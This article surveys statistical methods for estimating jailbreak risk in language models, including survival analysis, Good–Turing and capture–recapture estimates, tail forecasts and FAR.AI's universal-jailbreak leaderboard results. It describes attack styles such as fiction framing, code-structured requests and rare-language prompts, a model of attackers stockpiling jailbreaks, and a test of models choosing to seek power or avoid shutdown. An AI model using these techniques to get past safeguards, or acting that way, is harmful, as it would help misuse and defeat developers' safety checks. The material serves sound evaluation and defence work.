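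Suppose six testers attack a model. Three find a jailbreak, after 5, 20 and 60 hours, and three give up, after 10, 40 and 100 hours. The successful searches took 28 hours on average, but all six testers together searched for 235 hours and found three jailbreaks, or one per 78 hours. Statisticians call the three unsuccessful searches censored, because we know only that those testers would have needed longer than they spent.

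The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses censored searches without assuming that testers find failures at a constant rate. At each find, it multiplies the estimated chance that the model survives by the share of testers still searching who did not make that find. One of six testers finds a failure at 5 hours, so the estimate becomes 5/6. Another tester then gives up, leaving four. One of them finds a failure at 20 hours, and the estimate falls to 5/6 × 3/4, or 63%. Only two are still searching at 60 hours, when one finds a failure. This halves the estimated chance that the model withstands more than 60 hours of search by one tester, to 31%.

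The estimator assumes that red-teamers who stop would have been as likely to succeed as those who continue. But red-teamers often stop because they are getting nowhere, which leaves those who are making progress, so the estimate makes the model look weaker than it is.

The hazard is the chance that testers will find a failure in the next hour, or on the next try, given that they have found none so far. It was constant in the example of the hardened and soft models. A rising hazard could mean that testers are learning how the safeguards work, and a falling hazard could mean that they tried their best ideas first.

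In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small open models, repeating each request word for word until it worked or had failed ten times. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini withstood all ten tries on 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 93% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. The small difference between Llama and Qwen could be chance, but the gap between Phi-3 Mini and the other two is far too large to be.

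Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over the ten tries. Topol takes the early peak as a window in which the safeguards weaken. But if each try starts a new conversation, earlier tries can't have weakened them. More likely, the requests differed in difficulty. The easy ones succeeded early and dropped out, leaving the hard ones. The overall hazard would also fall in a mixture of hardened and soft models, even if each model's hazard was constant.

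Topol also understates one median by leaving out the requests that never succeeded, which is the mistake survival analysis is meant to prevent. It reports that Llama's median time to a jailbreak was 7 tries for requests about misinformation. Only one of those 20 requests succeeded, on its seventh try, so the true median is more than ten tries.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the measurements must be valid. To check the first condition, they recommend stating what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker cares about, and what resources and information the attacker has.

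A published comparison that they examine fails this condition. It gave one attack method a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 and an established method 31%, but the first method was allowed 392 answers per request and the established one only one. If all requests were equally hard, a method that worked on 0.56% of tries would reach 89% in 392 tries. On that assumption, the established method was about 55 times more likely to work on any one try.

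Even an average success rate per try doesn't determine how many requests a persistent attacker will get answered. If one request succeeds on 40% of tries and another never does, the average is 20%, and an attacker who tries each 49 times will almost certainly get only the first answered. If both succeed on 20% of tries, the average is also 20%, but the attacker will almost certainly get both answered. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama 2. When they increased the randomness of its answers, the average success rate per try hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose.

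Success rates should therefore be reported with the number of attempts. OpenAI does this in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, where the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The test leaves out the classifiers that protect the public version, so its results can't be compared with those from a test of a complete system.

The second condition fails when the automated judge makes more mistakes about one model than about another. If the judge recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly counts a share w of the unsuccessful attacks, then

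measured rate = s × true rate + w × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives (measured rate − w) / (s − w). The two models in the earlier example had measured rates of 60% and 46%. The judge had s = 90% and w = 30% for the first model, and s = 76% and w = 16% for the second, so the formula gives a true rate of 50% for both. To use the formula, testers need people to check a separate sample of the judge's decisions for each model.

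Counting failed attacks as successes matters most when safeguards are strong. If the true success rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the recorded successes will be false.

### Incident lists without a measure of use

After a model's release, the evidence shifts from tests to incidents. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that operators rarely record exposure (how much people used the system), so incident counts can't be turned into rates. Their examples include a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained invented references, and an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Such cases show how AI systems go wrong, but not how often, because we don't know how many other reports and chats went well.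 Pan and colleagues therefore use incident stories only to classify causes.

Suppose a developer hears of 20 incidents in one quarter and 40 in the next, while use of its model triples. Reported incidents per use have fallen by a third, even though the count has doubled. If customers have also become twice as likely to report the incidents they see, the actual rate per use has fallen by two thirds.

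Pan and colleagues want public registries that give the number of deployed systems, hours of work or uses of software tools alongside the incidents. Researchers on self-driving cars can already divide incidents by miles driven. For jailbreaks, the number of hostile attempts would be a better denominator than ordinary use, because most customers never try to break anything. Some people in the bounty programme may have been using their free access for other work, so Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. A developer could apply a similar filter to its deployment logs, although the filter would miss attackers who are careful or who spread their attempts over many accounts.

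### Finds that attackers keep to themselves

Some failures that searchers find never reach the record. Suppose a team searches for 1,000 hours and publishes nothing. If it would certainly have published any failure it found, its silence practically rules out the soft model of the first example. If it would have kept a failure secret half the time, the probability of silence is 50% if the model is soft and 95% if it is hardened. The probability of "soft" falls only from 10% to 5.5%, and searching longer hardly lowers it.

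Silence from ten such teams would be much stronger evidence, as long as each decides independently whether to publish. Non-disclosure agreements or a shared reason to wait can undermine that independence.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a July 2026 essay, proposes that attackers may prefer to save a good jailbreak for a later model. Using a jailbreak helps the developer discover and fix it, and more capable models are more valuable to misuse.

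In the essay's model, a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after a delay of Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). Capability doubles every τ months, and each doubling adds one unit to the value of a working jailbreak, which is worth one unit today. The expected value of waiting is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The best delay is easiest to find from the logarithm, −Δ × ln 2 / h + ln(1 + Δ/τ). Its derivative is −ln 2 / h + 1/(τ + Δ), which is zero when

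Δ = h/ln 2 − τ

If this is negative, the attacker should act at once. The value used for τ, 4.3 months, comes from estimates by the research group METR of how quickly the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | practically none | 100% | 1.0 |
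| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The last row corresponds to an estimate, cited in the essay, that secret flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years.

The delay is not very sensitive to the doubling time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Two later models were ahead of both trends. With a 12-month half-life, these estimates give delays of 9.3 and 12.6 months. Halving the essay's doubling time of 4.3 months would give a delay of 15.2 months.

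The half-life matters much more, and the essay doesn't measure it for jailbreaks. Five years is probably far too long, because developers replace models more often than most software companies replace their products. If a new model comes out every three months and half of the working jailbreaks fail on it, the half-life is three months and there is no point in waiting.

The assumption about value is just as important. If value doubled along with capability, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than τ should wait for as long as the growth continued. If value stopped growing at three times today's level, no one should wait longer than 8.6 months. The author acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than the model assumes.

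The model also assumes that attackers are very patient. Criminals may need money now, and a government may want a particular document this month. If an attacker discounts future gains at a rate r per month, the best delay becomes 1/(ln 2 / h + r) − τ. At 5% a month, the delay falls from 13 months to 5. The model also ignores quiet use. An attacker who can use a jailbreak a few times without anyone noticing can use it both now and later.

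The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence. The model is more useful for working out when stockpiling would benefit a group than for estimating how much of it happens. Academics and bounty hunters, by contrast, gain from reporting early, and their finds make up most of the public record.

If attackers save jailbreaks, many will surface soon after a more capable model launches, and the time since launch will understate the effort behind them. Suppose someone breaks the model in the first example within an hour of its release, using a technique that took 60 hours to develop on its predecessor. If the two models have similar safeguards, the relevant search time is 61 hours rather than one, so the probability that the new model is soft is 20% instead of 99%. The jailbreak is just as dangerous, though, because its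 owner can use it on the first day.

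## Estimating the failures nobody has found yet

The effort spent searching for failures shows how hard the known ones were to find. Three statistical methods use the pattern of known failures to estimate the unknown ones. Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, capture–recapture estimates the total number of flaws, and extrapolation from tails estimates an attacker's chance of success with many more tries than the testers made.

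### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a developer has recorded 200 failures of a deployed model and sorted them into families, and twelve of those families have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, the probability that the next failure belongs to a family not yet observed, is 12/200, or 6%.

To see why, we can pick one of the 200 failures at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. It is new compared with the other 199 only if it is the only member of its family, and the chance of that is 12 in 200. The unseen mass can only shrink as the record grows, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point here.

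Alan Turing developed the estimator while working to break the Enigma code, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953 with a different justification, having forgotten Turing's.

The same reasoning applies to families seen exactly once so far. The chance that the next failure belongs to one of them is about twice the number of families seen exactly twice, divided by n. With six families seen twice, this adds another 6%, so about one in eight of the next failures will come from a family the developer has seen at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) similarly extends the estimate for machine-learning systems in general, counting conditions that a system has encountered too rarely as well as those it has never encountered.

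The estimate can be well off in a small record. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is 36 percentage points, so the unseen mass could be as high as 42%. This guarantee is very pessimistic because it has to hold for every possible mix of common and rare families. A typical error here would be two or three percentage points, but the developer would need about 20,000 recorded failures to guarantee an error below four points.

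### From software testing to users

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, a form of automated software testing that feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to make it crash. Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-processing library and treated each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. At that rate, a new path would appear about every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the expected wait had risen to 15 minutes. The obvious alternative measure, the time since the last new path, sometimes changed by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

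No input had crashed the program. A new kind of crash requires a new path, so Böhme uses the chance of a new path as an upper bound on the chance of a crash. After 12 hours, that bound was 1 in 142,000. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much smaller upper bound, about 1 in 21 million. Good–Turing is more useful once failures have occurred and the question is how many new kinds will follow.

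Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same fraction to users' encounters with defects. They argue that the share of encounters whose defect appeared only once is an upper bound on the probability that a user meets an undiscovered defect. A defect seen once may be a fairly common one that turned up only once by chance, or it may come from a large reserve of very rare ones. They attribute all of these defects to the reserve, which can only raise the estimate. Most methods in software engineering, such as reliability growth models, instead estimate how many defects remain.

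The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the runs. Anyone who needs a real upper bound has to add a margin for chance.

The simulation also assumes that every encounter involves some defect, but most users of a deployed model never see a failure. If the 200 failures in the first example came from ten million requests, the failure rate is 20 per million requests. Of those failures, 6% should belong to undiscovered families, so the chance that the next request produces such a failure is about 1.2 in a million.

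Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas stress that the data must record how many users encountered each defect. Public bug lists usually have one entry per defect, no matter how many people encountered it. A bounty programme that logs only the first report of each jailbreak would make every family appear to have occurred only once, and the estimate would be 100%. Automatic logs of blocked and successful attacks are much better suited to the method.

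The counts also give a rough estimate of the number of unseen families, using the statistician Anne Chao's formula f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of families seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. With 12 and 6, the estimate is about 12 unseen families, which together account for 6% of future failures. The formula is in theory a lower bound, because any number of extremely rare families could exist without being observed, but its estimates can also be too high. After 12 hours, Böhme's fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the formula gave a total of about 6,370. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

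### Two teams and their overlap

Capture–recapture comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. Suppose two red teams search the same model separately. The first finds 30 flaws and the second finds 20, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team has therefore found a third of the first team's flaws. If it found a third of all flaws, its 20 are a third of the total, which must be 60:

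total = 30 × 20 / 10

The teams have found 40 distinct flaws, so about 20 remain undiscovered. A common variant, the Chapman formula, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives an estimated total of 58 flaws, and it can still produce an estimate when the teams find no flaws in common.

The calculation assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first team found it. But some flaws are easy for any team to find. Suppose the model has nine easy flaws, which both teams find, and 231 hard ones. The first team finds 21 of the hard flaws and the second finds 11. By chance, we would expect both teams to find 21 × 11 / 231 = 1 of the hard flaws. The teams again have 30 and 20 flaws with 10 in common, so the formula gives 60, but the true total is 240.

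In general, if both teams have the same chance of finding any particular flaw, but that chance varies between flaws, the estimate is too low by a factor of about

1 + (standard deviation of the chance / its mean)²

The same expression determined how far a first failure should raise an estimated failure rate. Red teams often make the problem worse by starting from the same public jailbreaks. The opposite error occurs when they specialise. If one team concentrates on biology and the other on hacking, they might find only two of the same flaws, and the formula would give an estimate of 300.

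More teams help, because the numbers of flaws found by one, two or three of them show how much the flaws differ in how easy they are to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four types of model, depending on whether bugs are equally easy to find and whether testers are equally skilled. Software engineers have used such models since the 1990s to decide when to stop inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

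Engineers can also check the method against a known number of defects. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments in which Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents before professionals inspected them. An AI developer could do the same by planting weaknesses in a test copy of a model and seeing how close the estimate from the red teams' overlap comes to the true number.

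### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

The third method measures how close each tested query came to producing a failure and extrapolates from the most dangerous queries, so it needs no list of flaws. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. It does this because a query the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 will almost always look safe in a single test.

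Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst of 100 typically has a p of 1 in 10⁶ and the worst of all 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of queries rises tenfold. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. That last query would produce the failure about once in 60 tries, although no query in the test had a p above 1 in 10⁴.

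The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a p of 1 in 10⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 1 in 3,000, roughly 50 times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using another AI model to generate 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from up to 90,000 queries, using Anthropic models from 2024. They also forecast the share of queries above a danger threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries. The table shows the average factor by which these forecasts missed, and the same figure for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

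| Quantity forecast | Fit to the top ten scores | Bell curve for all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 320 |

The average miss was a factor of 50, but most of these probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Jones and colleagues also report that their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the factor-of-50 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the top-ten method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

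To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when some query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

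The method also works when nobody is attacking the model. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match how it acts in real work.

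These extrapolations covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Deployed models answer billions a day, roughly a millionfold more than the largest test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would have been too expensive.

### Measuring rare answers cheaply

If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address this with importance sampling, an old method for estimating rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how probable it was under the original model relative to the copy. If 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the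 original, the estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach the same accuracy. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

Angell and colleagues also gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was far higher across 10,000 samples than with a single answer, rising from 1.6% to 74% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo 3 7B. Some of that rise may be due to errors by the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that get only safe answers will still show at least one "harmful" answer after 10,000 samples. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found such an effect when it repeated unchanged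 requests. A check for refusal phrases gave a 100% success rate, a stricter AI judge gave 50%, and an informal reading by people gave 42%.

A model's response to one wording of a request is a poor guide to how it will treat the topic, because small changes in wording can greatly change how often it gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia about once in a million tries, but to one rewording of it about one time in five.

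They then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the remaining 70%. If F is the share of tested requests with a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were close, but the test was easy. The split was random, so rewordings of the same question probably ended up on both sides, and the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one.

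### How success grows with repeated attempts

A persistent attacker tries each request many times, often with small random changes. If every request had the same chance of success and 40% of requests were still unanswered after 100 tries, only about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) would be unanswered after 1,000. The decline is much slower in real tests because requests differ in difficulty, as they probably did in Topol's tests.

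Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this with the beta distribution. Here it describes how the chance of success per try varies from one request to another. Averaged over a Beta(α, β) distribution, the chance (1 − p)^N that a request holds out for N tries becomes approximately a constant times N^(−α) when N is large. The share of requests still unanswered after N tries is then

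share unanswered after n tries × (n/N)^α

If α is 0.4 and 40% of requests are unanswered after 100 tries, 16% would be unanswered after 1,000 and 6% after 10,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success rates after 1,000. Their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

The value of α depends on the attack as well as the model, so an attack that works better on the first try can work worse over many tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a method that makes simple random changes to the text was less successful than a more sophisticated one on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth.

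Later work disputes the shape of the curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to a different attack and found two groups of requests, one that succeeded on nearly every try and one that rarely succeeded. No single beta distribution could describe both. Many requests never succeeded in 100 tries, and if some of those can never succeed, the success rate will level off below 100%.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) finds that the exponent α rises slowly as the number of tries grows, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would understate a very persistent attacker's success. Biroli's five-parameter alternative, fitted to at most 100 variations of each request on five small open models, predicted success rates at 10,000 variations.

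Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that with a strong attack on a weak model, the share of unanswered requests falls even faster. The decline is exponential, as if even the hardest request had a fixed minimum chance of success. Stronger models kept the slower decline. Biroli thinks the exponential phase could come from the limited size of the test sets. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the share unanswered must fall exponentially, even if harder requests exist outside the list.

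### Attackers who learn

These methods assume that future failures will arise the same way as past ones. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step. Böhme's estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer could generate.

Many fuzzers, which test software with automatically generated inputs, keep any input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in such searches, and that an engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared three estimators meant for this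 kind of search on real programs. One underestimated the risk by an average factor of about 2,600, and the other two overestimated it by average factors of roughly 30 and 70.

Jailbreakers learn similarly, because a partial answer shows them what to vary next. They also copy each other. Suppose someone publishes one of the jailbreaks in the first example, and 800 copied attacks are added to the 200 recorded failures. The Good–Turing estimate drops from 6% to 1.2%. The lower figure is correct for the next failure, which will probably be another copy, but an attacker looking for something new is as likely to find it as before. Developers should therefore record attackers who search separately from those who copy.

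One way to account for attackers learning from earlier attempts is to count a whole campaign as a single attempt. If 20 teams each start from scratch and spend 40 hours on a model, their campaigns are roughly independent, even though the attempts within each one are not. If none of them finds a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the next such team's chance of success is about 14%. This is much higher than a bound based on tens of thousands of individual prompts, but it allows for learning within each campaign. It doesn't cover methods that none of the teams knew.

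### When two jailbreaks count as one

Good–Turing and capture–recapture estimates also depend on how people sort failures into families. Suppose the developer in the first example sorts the same 200 failures in three ways.

| Failures count as the same if they share | Families seen once | Estimated chance that the next failure is new |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 150 | 75% |
| An underlying cause | 12 | 6% |
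| A broad technique | 1 | 0.5% |

All three estimates can be correct because each measures a different quantity. A developer who blocks known prompts word for word needs the first, and a developer planning how many separate fixes to make needs the second.

Lee and Böhme measured how much sorting too finely inflates the estimate. In one 24-hour run, 425 pieces of code had been reached exactly once, but many of them always ran together, so they formed only 59 groups. When the fuzzer then generated the same number of inputs again, 58 of the new inputs reached new code. Counting groups predicted that number almost exactly, while counting pieces overestimated it sevenfold.

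Sorting jailbreaks into families is harder, because nobody can trace a jailbreak through a model the way engineers trace an input through code. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an attack's novelty by its distance from known examples. With such a score, the number of families depends on how far an attack must be from known examples to count as new.

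Ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals from genetic samples. A laboratory error can create a "ghost", a nonexistent animal that will never be caught again, which raises the population estimate. If the two red teams described five of their ten shared flaws so differently that nobody recognised the matches, the overlap would fall to five and the estimated total would double from 60 to 120.

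A developer can only guess at the right grouping until it has tried a fix and seen which jailbreaks the fix stops, so it should calculate the estimate under at least two groupings. Tail forecasts avoid this problem because they count harmful answers whatever the cause, so they also don't show how many separate flaws the developer has to fix.

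## Whether one failure predicts others in the same model

Every failure belongs to many groups, and what a developer should expect after seeing a failure also depends on which group it uses. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Suppose someone gets a model to explain how to make an explosive by presenting the request as part of a novel. The developer might now worry about other requests presented as fiction, other questions about explosives, everything the same classifier is meant to block, or anything that exploits the same gap in the model's training.

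### Partial pooling

A developer could assume that an untested type of attack will succeed exactly as often as the one it has just seen, or that the two have nothing to do with each other. Partial pooling is a compromise between these. If the failure rates of two attack types have the same average and the same spread across models, and correlate at ρ, the best straight-line estimate for the untested type is

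mean + ρ × (observed − mean)

Suppose the average failure rate is 5%, and a new model fails 45% of the time against one type of attack. The estimate for the other type is 29% if ρ is 0.6 and 9% if ρ is 0.1.

If one type of failure varies more between models than the other, the estimate must use ρ multiplied by the standard deviation of the untested type divided by that of the tested type. When the untested type has half the standard deviation of the tested one, the estimate at a ρ of 0.6 is 17% rather than 29%.

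The formula also treats the 45% as exact. If it comes from 9 successes in 20 attempts, part of the excess is probably luck. If true rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the beta-binomial estimate of this model's true rate is 39%, which lowers the estimate for the untested type from 29% to 25%.

### Topic, technique and cause

Measuring whether one failure predicts others requires tests that try several attacks on several topics. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sent 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to three Anthropic models, using two kinds of attack on all three. In the search attack, another AI model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewords the request once, without feedback.

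A failure on one topic is a useful but imperfect warning about other attacks on the same topic. On Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, the success rates of the search and persuasion attacks correlate at 0.84 across the ten categories. Both did relatively well on criminal and economic requests (11.3% for search and 15.7% for persuasion) and badly on cybersecurity (1.1% and 1.2%). On Claude Opus 4.8, the correlation is 0.55. Search succeeded on 18.6% of child-safety requests, by far its best category, while persuasion succeeded on only 2.9%.

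A failure on one topic is much weaker evidence about other topics. The two attacks together succeeded in 45.6% of attempts to get Fable 5.1 to help with psychological manipulation, but in only about 1% of attempts on cybersecurity. Someone who used the manipulation rate to predict the cybersecurity rate would have overestimated it about fortyfold.

Attack techniques differ just as much. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published attacks on ten models. Every attack succeeded at least half of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of OpenAI's early models, so failure under one attack was a good predictor of failure under the others. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from 2025, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never succeeded and another succeeded 94% of the time.

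The 30 attacks worked on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, an average of 9% of the time, and 15 of them never worked. But one worked 82% of the time and another 51%. A tester who picked five of the attacks at random would have had a 69% chance of missing both of those.

Grouping attacks by form explains part of the variation. On GPT-5.1, attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as code, worked 65% of the time on average, compared with 26% for attacks that disguised the request. On GPT-OSS-120B, formal-structure attacks worked only 2% of the time.

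Some apparent differences between techniques come from the scoring. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that a program looking for keywords counted 96.0% of attacks in little-used languages as successful, while an AI judge with stricter instructions counted 2.7%. A developer who trusted the higher figure would see an alarming weakness and predict a similar weakness to other attacks.

A model could also fail against different jailbreak techniques because they exploit the same internal weakness. *Jailbreak steering generalization* (2024) found preliminary evidence that various types of jailbreak work through similar internal mechanisms. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the attack fixed and varied only the harmless context around it. The attack's success rate had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's internal activity along a single direction.

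If one internal quantity determines whether the model refuses, anything that shifts it toward compliance should make many attacks more likely to work. But this can't fully explain the results for a model like GPT-5.1, which always resisted some attacks and almost never resisted others. Attacks must also differ in how far they shift that quantity in a given model, or in which other safeguards they trigger.

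### FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations

FAR.AI's leaderboard tries many related attacks on each model, so it shows how often a model that fails against one attack also fails against others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 ingredients, such as ways to frame, disguise or follow up a request. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

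Between late June and mid-July 2026, FAR.AI tested the combinations on 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half of those went on to 24 other requests, and those that worked on at least half of the 24 went on to all 72. FAR.AI calls a combination universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

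| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For the two newer models, they use the rule of three to estimate that an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend more than about $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

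Testing found dozens of universal jailbreaks in each of two models and none in the other two. Suppose the two clean models have no universal jailbreaks of this kind, and a tester attacks one of the four models without knowing which. Before the test, the chance that a random combination is universal is 2.0%, the average of the four rates. After 100 combinations have failed, the tester is probably facing a clean model, and the chance for the next combination is 0.14%. If that one works, the clean models are ruled out, and the chance for the one after it rises to 1.9%, about fourteen times higher.

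This is the small-α case from the beta-binomial model, where a single failure moves the estimate a long way.

However, 63 jailbreaks are not 63 separate flaws. Many share ingredients, and Timm and colleagues correct for this when they estimate the cost of finding one. They measure the overlap between two combinations as the number of ingredients they share, divided by the number of different ingredients in the two together, leaving out any ingredient that every combination contains. If n equally reliable jailbreaks have an average overlap of s, they count as

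n / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

Ten jailbreaks whose ingredients overlap by half on average count as only 1.8 jailbreaks. The full estimate also includes the cost of screening combinations and confirming that one works reliably. The total is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Overlap in ingredients is only a rough proxy for a shared cause, since two jailbreaks with no ingredients in common could still exploit the same weakness.

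### Experts and random search found the same weak spots

The expert's combinations succeeded far more often than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% were, compared with 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most random ones worked in just one.

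Timm and colleagues then compared average success rates for the ten pairs of a weak model and a domain. Random search and expert search ranked the pairs in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.93). They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover new kinds of weakness. If so, a developer could use random tests instead of expert search to find out where its model is weak, though they would greatly understate how weak it is.

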